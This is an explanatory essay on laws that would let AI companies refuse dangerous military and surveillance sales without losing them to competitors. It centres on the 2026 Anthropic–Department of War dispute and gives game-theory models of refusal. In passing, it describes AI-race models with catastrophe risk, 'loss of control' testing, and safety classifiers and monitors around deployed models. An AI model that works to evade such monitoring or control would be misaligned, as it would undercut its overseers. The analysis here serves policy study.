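# Regulation that lets AI companies refuse dangerous customers without losing to competitors

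## Why a company might ask for a law against its own sales

AI companies sometimes decide that a sale is too dangerous to make. Refusing the customer costs the company revenue and may not prevent the danger, because the customer can often buy something similar from a competitor. Some AI companies have therefore asked governments for a binding law or regulation, with penalties, that forbids all covered companies from making such sales. Under such a rule, a company can refuse a dangerous contract without losing it to a competitor.

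The question matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced it in early 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, which neither side disputes. In July 2025 the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told the company to drop every limit on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns.

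Hegseth did have other AI companies to turn to. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly just agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions, according to *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, a Just Security commentary from the week of the dispute. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached an agreement on February 27, the day Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic ran out. The President also ordered every federal agency that day to stop using Anthropic's products, and the two sides then went to court.

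OpenAI disputes that it signed terms a more careful competitor had refused. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company listed the same two limits as Anthropic, added a third on high-stakes automated decisions, and argued that its technical safeguards protect all three better than Anthropic's contract had. It is therefore uncertain whether the uses Anthropic refused moved to OpenAI. But the department could get a frontier model without settling with Anthropic, and everyone in the negotiations knew it.

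### The problem and the proposed fix

Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each member of a group acts sensibly on its own but the group ends up with a result that none of them wanted. Suppose three companies could each supply a surveillance agency, and all three think the use is too dangerous. Each would be content if nobody sold. But each knows that if it refuses, the agency can buy from one of the others, so each has a reason to sign first. The agency then gets its system from a company that would have preferred that nobody supply it.

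This can happen even if none of the three is greedy. The Just Security commentary describes how an executive might reason that if the Pentagon is going to deploy AI anyway, it is better that it use their company's technology. The commentary treats this as cynical opportunism, and it may be, but a sincere executive could reason the same way, believing that the company's product is safer than the one the customer would otherwise buy.

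In *Facial recognition* (2018), Microsoft asked governments to regulate software that identifies people by their faces, so that technology firms would not be "forced to choose between social responsibility and market success". It wanted a legal minimum that every competitor would have to meet.

Such a floor removes the competitive penalty for refusing a customer, which is the extra harm a company suffers when the money, the experience and the customer's goodwill go to a competitor. The company still loses the sale, since a developer that may not supply the surveillance agency earns nothing from it, just as if it had chosen to refuse. The floor also changes the bargaining, because a customer can no longer answer a refusal by pointing to other vendors.

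How much the law helps a company depends on how many of the customer's other options it covers. If a foreign company can still sell to the customer, or the customer can download a capable model and run it on its own machines, some of the refused business goes there. If that share, the leakage, is large enough, the companies under the law end up about where they would have been if they had refused alone. Whether a company comes out ahead also depends on how much it earns from the sale and how much the harm would cost it.

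### Which customers and uses

The sales in question fall into five groups.

- Armed forces. Anthropic's example is weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, for which Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that today's models are not reliable enough. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)
- Police and surveillance agencies. The worry is continuous tracking of people through cameras, or software that assembles scattered records into a picture of one person's life.
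- Companies tied to rival states. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.
- Dangerous uses by any customer, such as cyberattack. Here the buyer may look ordinary, and the seller has to object to what the buyer does with the model.
- Release of an unsafe model. The company in effect refuses the whole market for a time, which is why Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or pause together, as Quartz (2026) reported.

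The politics of such a law depend on the customer. A government that fears a rival state has its own reasons to forbid sales to that state's companies, so a seller who asks for a ban meets little resistance. When the customer is the army or the police, the government would have to write a rule that restricts its own purchases.

### Usage policies and "any lawful use"

AI companies mostly set limits through a usage policy, a list in the contract of things the customer agrees not to do with the model. These policies can be quite permissive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's policy for military users had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things.

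A usage policy alone does not prevent misuse. The court described Anthropic's military policy as purely contractual because the company had no technical means to enforce it, could not see military users' prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but the government version had only a monitor that recorded risk scores Anthropic could not read.

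OpenAI instead runs its model for the department only in the cloud, keeps control of the safety software around it, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests), and involves staff with security clearances. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself whether the customer has broken the rules. If that works as described, it is an advantage over a written promise, though it depends on how well OpenAI's staff and classifiers can recognise violations in classified work.

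"Any lawful use" is a contract term that lets a government customer use the model for everything the law permits, with no further limits set by the seller. In a January 9 memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered officials to put this language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

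The phrase is a safeguard against uses that the law clearly forbids, but not against those the law has not yet covered. Amodei gives the example of commercial data. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine those records on a huge scale. An agency that did this might not break any law, and so might not breach its contract. The Just Security commentary adds that the meaning of "lawful" depends partly on classified legal interpretations and executive discretion, which a supplier cannot see or audit.

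OpenAI's published contract allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Where none of them requires human control, the clause has no effect. OpenAI says that a cloud-only system could not power such weapons, and that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. A few days after signing, the company obtained firmer wording that bars anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) found it unclear how the contract could both permit any lawful purpose and contain the limits that Anthropic had sought.

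The term also changes how a worried developer can get a new limit on use. Under a usage policy, it negotiates with its customer. Once the customer insists that every supplier allow any lawful use, the law is the main limit left, and the remaining way to tighten the terms for everyone is to change the law.

### Three ways to refuse

A company can refuse a customer or a use on its own, without an agreement with competitors or anyone's permission, and it can act as soon as it decides to. But it has no control over other sellers, and the case of Anthropic shows how quickly a determined customer can turn to them.

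Competitors could instead agree with each other not to serve the customer. The Just Security commentary urged this in February, arguing that because there are few frontier models, OpenAI, Google and xAI had leverage over the Pentagon only if they stood with Anthropic. A joint refusal would directly address the competitive penalty. But agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law, which protects competition, and antitrust lawyers call this kind a group boycott.

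In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). This is only an accusation, and it concerns the pace of development rather than a refused customer, but a company lawyer would consider it carefully before approving a call to a competitor about the Pentagon.

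Antitrust experts also don't seem eager to let AI companies refuse customers jointly. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted the antitrust agencies to issue guidance instead. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. A company that joins an agreement to refuse customers and then quietly sells to them also faces no penalty unless the others can enforce the agreement, which may itself be illegal.

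Unlike voluntary refusal, a binding rule gives companies legal cover to refuse a customer and penalizes those that sell anyway. But a rule is slow to pass, and Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes beyond recognition in that time. A rule also needs a majority of legislators who agree that the use is dangerous, and a company that is sure of its own judgment may never persuade them.

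### Rules for sellers and rules for buyers

A law can stop a transaction with a seller-side rule, which forbids companies to supply a given customer or use, or with a buyer-side rule, which forbids the customer, often a government agency, to buy or use the product in a given way.

Amodei's essay asks for rules on both sellers and buyers. For sellers, he wants mandatory outside testing of models above a certain amount of computing power, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. For buyers, he wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and end the purchase of bulk personal data for surveillance. Microsoft's 2018 proposal also limited the buyer. It would have let police use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance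 of a particular person in public only with a court order or in an emergency that threatened death or serious injury.

A seller-side rule can restrict sales to customers the legislature has no power over, such as a company in a rival state, but those customers can still turn to any supplier outside the rule's scope. A buyer-side rule avoids this problem, because an agency that may not carry out mass surveillance may not do it with a foreign model, a free one or one it built itself. However, it binds only buyers within the law's reach, and when the buyer is the government, one part of the state has to enforce the rule against another, sometimes in secret.

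The buyer-side rule is especially attractive to a company facing an "any lawful use" clause, because the clause no longer covers a use once the law forbids it. The company can then sign the same contract as everyone else without having to refuse anything. But this works only if the rule forbids something that is currently legal. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens. A ban in those terms does little about surveillance that is already legal.

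### Who wants such rules and who objects

Companies that ask for binding rules, including Anthropic and Microsoft, say such rules would let them act responsibly without losing out to competitors who do not. Critics suspect regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it should restrain. When AI companies sought a broad antitrust exemption in 2026 so that they could slow development together, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials in the same administration also object to the refusals themselves. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, that authority over the military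 belongs to the President and the Department of War, "not a tech company". That objection to letting a company decide has much less force against a limit that Congress writes into law.

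## When a company gains from a rule that forbids its own sale

A company might ask for a ban on its own sales out of conscience or self-interest, but either way it has to expect to do better with the ban than without it. A simple model of two companies, using made-up numbers in millions of dollars, illustrates when it would.

### Two companies and one contract

A customer wants an AI model for a dangerous use, and two companies could supply it. Each decides whether to bid or refuse before it knows what the other has done. If both bid, each wins half the time. The result depends on three amounts:

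- g is the profit from the contract, here 200. (Anthropic's agreement with the Department of War was worth up to $200 million, but that is revenue, and the profit would be smaller.)
- h is the seller's own cost from the use. Staff may resign, the company's reputation may suffer, victims may sue, and executives may have to live with a sale they think is wrong.
- r is the competitive penalty, or what a company loses when its competitor wins the contract, here 150.

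Suppose h is 120. The winner earns 200 and bears costs of 120, so it gains 80 overall, while the loser is 150 worse off. If both companies bid, each has an even chance of winning or losing, for an average loss of 35. If only one bids, it gains 80 and the other loses 150. If both refuse, each gets 0.

Neither company will refuse under these conditions. If it expects the competitor to bid, bidding (−35) is better than refusing (−150). If it expects the competitor to refuse, bidding (80) is still better than refusing (0). So both bid and end up with −35, when they would have had 0 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law against the sale would leave each company with 0 instead of −35, so each should be willing to spend up to 35 on persuading legislators to pass one.

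*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-theory dilemmas about AI safety, includes a much similar scenario. Two fictional AI companies consider a joint standard against abuse. If both are strict, both lose some "lucrative but risky customers". If only one is strict, most of those customers go to the other, and the strict company gets its worst outcome. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which developers race to build artificial general intelligence. Under some conditions, competition pushes them to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money, just as both companies here bid for a contract that costs them 35 on average.

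### How the answer depends on the seller's own cost

The kind of situation the companies are in depends on h. The table gives one company's average result for four values of h, with g and r unchanged.

| h | Both bid | It refuses, competitor bids | It bids, competitor refuses | Both refuse | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | −150 | 200 | 0 | Bids and opposes a rule |
| 120 | −35 | −150 | 80 | 0 | Bids and wants a rule |
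| 250 | −100 | −150 | −50 | 0 | Refuses if it trusts the competitor to refuse |
| 400 | −175 | −150 | −200 | 0 | Refuses alone |

A company that sees nothing wrong with the use (h = 0) makes 25 on average from competing for the contract, so a ban would only cost it money. At h = 250, the company loses more from the sale than it earns, but it still bids if it expects its competitor to, because losing the contract would be worse. The company refuses regardless of what its competitor does only when h is very high.

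The general condition takes two steps. When both bid, each company gets (g − h − r)/2 on average.

1. The company will not refuse alone if bidding against a competitor beats refusing, so (g − h − r)/2 must be greater than −r. That simplifies to g − h > −r.
2. The company prefers the rule if competing for the contract leaves it worse off than 0, so (g − h − r)/2 must be less than 0. That simplifies to g − h < r.

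A company therefore wants the rule but will not refuse alone when g − h lies between −r and r. With g at 200 and r at 150, h can be anywhere between 50 and 350. The range is wide because r is large. If losing to a competitor cost nothing, the range would shrink to a single point, and a company would make the sale only if it liked it.

Real companies also differ. Suppose one has an h of 400 and its competitor an h of 0. The cautious company refuses and loses 150, and the competitor takes the contract and earns 200. A ban would be worth 150 to the cautious company, more than it was worth to either company in the prisoner's dilemma, and would cost its competitor 200. So a company that has already refused alone can be the strongest supporter of a rule, and the company that replaced it the strongest opponent. Anthropic fits the first description, since it refused and has also asked for legislation.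 Whether OpenAI fits the second is much less clear, since it said it holds the same two limits.

### Hockey players and helmets

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He started from a Newsweek report on why professional hockey players did not wear helmets, even after a stick had injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Some players were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player thought it foolish to go without a helmet, but did so because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players who vote on the question in secret ballots almost always favor a rule requiring helmets.

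Schelling's paper studies either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. He divided the cases where people end up with a worse outcome than they could have into two groups. In the first, people will keep to the better outcome once they reach it or confidently expect it, and communication may be enough to bring it about. In the second, each person would still gain by choosing differently, so the group needs coercion, an enforceable contract or some other way to tie each person's choice to everyone else's. The companies with h = 250 belong to the first group and those with h = 120 to the second.

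The helmets could fit either case. If players went without only to avoid ridicule, a player would wear a helmet once everyone else did, and the league would need only to get them all to switch at once. If a bareheaded player sees or skates better, he gains by taking his helmet off when the others keep theirs on, and the league has to enforce the rule. A vote in favor of helmets does not show which case applies. A company's call for regulation doesn't show this either, because companies with an h of 120 and companies with an h of 250 would both vote for a ban.

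Schelling also noticed that a rule can change how a choice looks. People might think a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet is a coward, but nobody thinks that of a baseball player whose league requires a batting helmet. Something similar probably holds for AI companies. A company that chooses to turn down the military can look disloyal, but the military has less reason to resent a company that refuses because a statute requires it. The rule may therefore be worth more to the company than the model implies.

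### How much trust a promise needs

At h = 250, a promise might replace the law. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, set out how to calculate how much the companies would have to trust each other for this to work. They were interested in companies that cut corners on safety to develop faster, but they also counted the revenue a company loses by refusing to build a facial recognition system as a cost of acting responsibly. In their framework, a company should cooperate when it expects a better result on average from cooperating than from not cooperating, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate.

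Let p be the probability that the competitor refuses. A company that refuses gets 0 if the competitor also refuses and −150 if the competitor bids. A company that bids gets −50 if the competitor refuses and −100 if the competitor also bids. Both choices average −75 when p is 50%, so each company refuses if it is more than 50% confident that the other will. This threshold falls as h rises, from 87.5% at h = 210, where the sale is barely unattractive, to 20% at h = 300.

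Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more trust that the other company will cooperate
- a larger gain when both cooperate
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain for a company that takes advantage of the other's cooperation
- a worse result when neither cooperates

Fines work partly by reducing what a company gains from taking advantage of competitors. Openness about plans and actions works through trust, which can build up or collapse because a company that sees its competitor losing confidence in it has reason to lose confidence in return. The paper acknowledges that its split between cooperating and defecting is too simple, because real companies may disagree about whether one of them has broken a promise. That would be a serious problem for a promise not to support "mass surveillance", a term that two companies can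 define differently in good faith.

Anthropic has made a similar conditional offer about the pace of development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". This does not prove that Anthropic is in the h = 250 position, because a company with an h of 120 would make the same offer. It too prefers that both refuse, but it would sell once its competitor had held back, so the offer depends on verification. Felstead also describes the 2023 open letter that asked all labs to pause the training of new models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

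People behaved similarly in the simulated race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If companies act the same way, a company is most likely to break its promise when it is falling behind, even if its h has not changed.

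### How large the penalty must be

When h is 120, a promise not to sell cannot hold, because a company that sells while its competitor refuses gains 80. To remove that gain, a law must impose an expected penalty above 80. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities catch the seller. If they catch one violation in five, the fine must exceed 400, twice the profit from the contract.

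That is enough only if each company believes that the other is obeying. A company that expects its competitor to sell in secret gains more by selling too, because the contract earns it 80 and spares it the loss of 150. To deter it, the expected penalty must exceed 230, which requires a fine above 1,150. Early and visible enforcement may therefore matter more than the size of the fine, since it persuades companies that their competitors are not cheating.

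At h = 250, much weaker enforcement is enough. A company that trusts its competitor to obey doesn't want to sell even without a penalty, and an expected penalty of only 100 will deter a company that lacks that trust. The law works there mainly by giving each company a reason to expect the other to obey.

One in five may be too high an estimate of the detection rate for military and intelligence customers, whose work is often classified. The court found that Anthropic could not see what military users typed into its model. A regulator could have an even harder time finding out whether a company had quietly loosened its terms.

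### When other sellers fill the gap

The rule is worth less to the two covered companies if the customer can buy from a seller the law doesn't cover. Suppose the customer turns to such a seller only when both companies refuse, and that each company loses 150 if the uncovered seller gets the contract, just as it would if the other covered company had won. If uncovered sellers win one refused contract in ten, each covered company averages −15 under the rule, compared with 0 if they won none and −35 if both companies bid. If uncovered sellers win more than 35/150 of refused contracts, or about 23%, both companies would rather compete.

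The limit is higher for a company that dislikes the sale more. At h = 250, the company gains from the rule until leakage reaches about 67%. The limit is also higher if the outside seller is less of a threat to the company elsewhere. If losing a contract to a foreign company costs 75 instead of 150, the 23% limit rises to about 47%.

Schelling generalizes this test by asking how large a group must be before its members gain from restraint even though everyone else carries on. He calls that number k. Whether whaling ships gain by agreeing to limit their catch depends mainly on how many ships stay outside the agreement. If too many of those ships hunt freely, the ships that limit their catch will be no better off for it, however many of them there are.

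A holdout does more damage with contracts than with whaling, because a single willing seller can serve the customer. Suppose there are three companies with an h of 120 and two refuse. The third takes the contract, and the refusers lose 150 each. If all three had bid, each would have lost about 73 on average. The two refusers are therefore worse off than if nobody had refused, and a group is worth joining only if it includes every company able to do the work.

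### When the companies meet again

The model treats the contract as a single event, but AI companies will compete for many. Two companies with an h of 120 could then both refuse to sell without any law, if each expects the other to retaliate. A company that sells once gains 80. If the competitor responds by bidding for every later contract, the first company loses 35 on each of them. Selling stops being worthwhile when the chance that each contract is followed by another is above roughly 70%. The threat of retaliation only works if the competitor finds out about the sale in time to respond.

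Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied a more complex game of this kind. Two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their AI, while the safe level of capability rises at a steady rate. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. If the more advanced AI exceeds the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, the leader always slows down so the safe level can catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The same pattern appears in the table above as h rises from 120 to 250 to 400.

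Secrecy makes restraint harder in their game. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by cheating. This suggests that an unwritten understanding about which customers to refuse would be weakest for classified contracts, where a competitor might not learn of the sale for years.

### More than two companies

Adding competitors generally raises the risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this in a model where several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model's counterpart to r is enmity, which is how much a team minds another team's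 success. It runs from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, and the benefit grows with its enmity. But it also runs a greater risk of disaster if it wins. The team stops cutting when the two effects balance. Suppose that no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and that the largest possible difference in skill matters as much as the difference between no safety and full safety. With two teams at full enmity, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams at full enmity, the chance is 80%. With two teams at half enmity, both choose full safety.

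Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams usually take more risks when they know how skilled the others are, whereas openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another. Knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut back on safety, and they have no chance to punish others for doing so.

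Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the effect of one company slowing down with that of a rule binding every company. His model has three labs and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race at full speed, a figure he takes from a published scenario and treats as the top of a range. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule binds all three, it falls to 6%. One lab's restraint achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the rule does. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, and he presents them as an illustration.

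In Gan's model, the lone lab still achieves something because part of the danger comes from its own research. But refusing a customer may achieve nothing if a competitor then supplies the same thing.

### Costs that fall on everyone else

The payoff model leaves out harm to the public, because h covers only what the seller suffers from the use. If a surveillance system did enormous harm to the people it watched but none to its maker, h would be 0 and the maker would oppose a ban that those people badly needed.

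Companies can also gain from a ban on a sale they see nothing wrong with. With three companies bidding and h at 0, each wins 200 a third of the time and loses 150 otherwise, for an average loss of about 33. All three would welcome a ban to escape the expensive contest, even if the customer would use the product well. Schelling warned in a footnote that the people who need to organize their restraint may be racketeers or would-be monopolists, and then it is "their problem, not necessarily ours".

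The American cigarette industry may be an example. In 1969 the chairman of Philip Morris told a Senate subcommittee that all nine US manufacturers were ready to stop advertising on television and radio, according to Time's *Tobacco*. Their campaigns were expensive and competitive, and a company that stopped alone risked losing smokers to the rest. They asked for protection from antitrust lawsuits, and Congress then banned the broadcast advertisements from January 1971. The political scientist Gideon Doron calls the ban fully compatible with the industry's interest and notes that cigarette consumption, which had been falling, began to rise, although other things may have caused the rise. The manufacturers also had another reason to like the deal. The networks had been required to run antismoking messages since 1967, and Time reported that broadcasters might be allowed to drop them once the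 cigarette commercials were gone.

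## What happened to companies that refused alone

In the two-company model, a company refuses alone only when it dislikes the sale very strongly, and a competitor then takes the contract. Something close to this happened when Google and then Anthropic turned down work for the US military. Google's promise lasted less than seven years. Anthropic has kept its two limits, but the government went much further than taking its business elsewhere.

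### Two promises that gave way

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. When the work became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to keep the company out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Pichai then published AI principles that listed things Google would not build, including weapons, and surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. He said Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

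The refusal cost Google little at the time. The Maven contract brought in about $15 million, although leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff hoped for $250 million a year. That October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. The military found other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the Maven work, and by 2025 its Maven contract had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion.

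In February 2025 Google deleted its list of the kinds of AI products it would not build. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals that include national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer rules out any particular kind of product.

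Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company then quietly rewrote the policy without those words, keeping a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that the old wording had made it unclear whether it could do national security work it approved of, such as helping a Pentagon research agency secure open-source software. Later that year, it partnered with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defenses against drones.

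Neither company said it had changed its policy to win contracts, and the reasons they gave may be sincere. But Hassabis and Manyika's reason resembles the one the Pentagon contractors' executives might give, with rival countries in place of rival companies. Such promises are also easy to withdraw. Google's employees forced the company to make its promise in 2018, but no one could make the company keep it in 2025. Anthropic withdrew a different kind of promise in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development.

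### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was an eager military supplier. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Amodei said the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's contracts already contained the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance when the Defense Department's counterintelligence agency cleared it for top-secret work, after vetting it for 18 months. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

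In the summer of 2025 the department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The quarrel began that fall over plans to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Between early December and early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

Anthropic objected to the two uses for different reasons. Amodei objected to mass surveillance mainly because of gaps in the law, which more reliable technology would not close, though he also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because the models were not reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense and offered to work with the department on improving the models' reliability,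 but he said the department had not accepted the offer.

Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier, so Anthropic was willing to lose the contract. It told the court that it would not drop the limits because doing so "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In terms of the earlier model, Anthropic was claiming a very high h.

### The ultimatum

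Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government uses to deny contracts to suppliers that might spy on or sabotage its systems. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the government direct private companies to meet national defense needs.

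Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one was based on Claude being a danger to national security and the other on it being essential. But they worked together as bargaining tactics, because a company that stopped supplying the government could lose its other customers, while one that tried to continue on its own terms might be forced to accept the government's.

On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree. President Trump issued an order to federal agencies the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, giving those that already relied on Anthropic's technology six months to phase it out. Hegseth then issued a broader order. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) quotes him as writing that anyone who did business with the military could no longer "conduct any commercial activity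 with Anthropic".

Taken literally, that order could have destroyed the company, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are both military contractors. The formal letter that reached Anthropic on March 4 was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only customers who used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department, which left the vast majority of customers unaffected. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

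The department did not act as though it feared sabotage. It expected Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using the model. Immediately after announcing the ban, the department was still seeking a contract with the company and saying the two sides were "very close". Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether that law can force a developer to remove limits on its model.

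### Who took the work

OpenAI announced its agreement, which included a conditional limit on autonomous weapons, within hours of the deadline. It said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the department had agreed, all the suppliers would have had the same minimum limits without a law or an agreement among themselves, though the department could have withdrawn those limits at any time.

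The other two companies with 2025 agreements accepted looser terms. xAI's agreement reportedly contained no restrictions. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allows any lawful government purpose. It reportedly includes a statement that the system is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, which is much weaker than a ban on those uses. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no power to veto lawful operations.

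The department had three replacements for Anthropic within about two months, and each accepted less control over military use than Anthropic had wanted. Moving to them took longer. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-June the department said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single AI provider. Up to a third therefore still ran on Claude more than three months after the order to remove it. This suggests that Claude was hard to replace in some jobs, and that Anthropic had more bargaining power in February than Hegseth's remark about other vendors implied, although not enough to change the outcome.

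In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in each of its two lawsuits. More than 30 people, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed the California brief in their personal capacities. They argued that a department unhappy with Anthropic's terms could have cancelled the contract and bought from another company, and that without public law on these uses, the limits developers put on their own systems are a vital safeguard. They wanted the law to protect Anthropic's right to refuse contracts that their own companies were signing.

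The deal also caused problems for OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over it, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that the rushed announcement had looked opportunistic. A few days later, after this criticism, OpenAI obtained firmer wording on surveillance. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have improved the terms on which a competitor sold, an effect the two-company model leaves out. But OpenAI might have sought that wording anyway, and the improvement does not extend to xAI.

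### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The department had used two different procurement laws to exclude Anthropic. The company challenged both on March 9, in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law the department relied on | A defense procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
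| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the measures while the case went on | April 8: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |
| Appeals | Government appealed the March order on April 2 | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

In her August ruling, Lin wrote that the department was free to buy AI from whomever it liked, but that the broad measures against Anthropic were illegal. The government had first justified the measures by suggesting that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after deployment. It later dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin found that the measures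 were retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to military judgment from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk.

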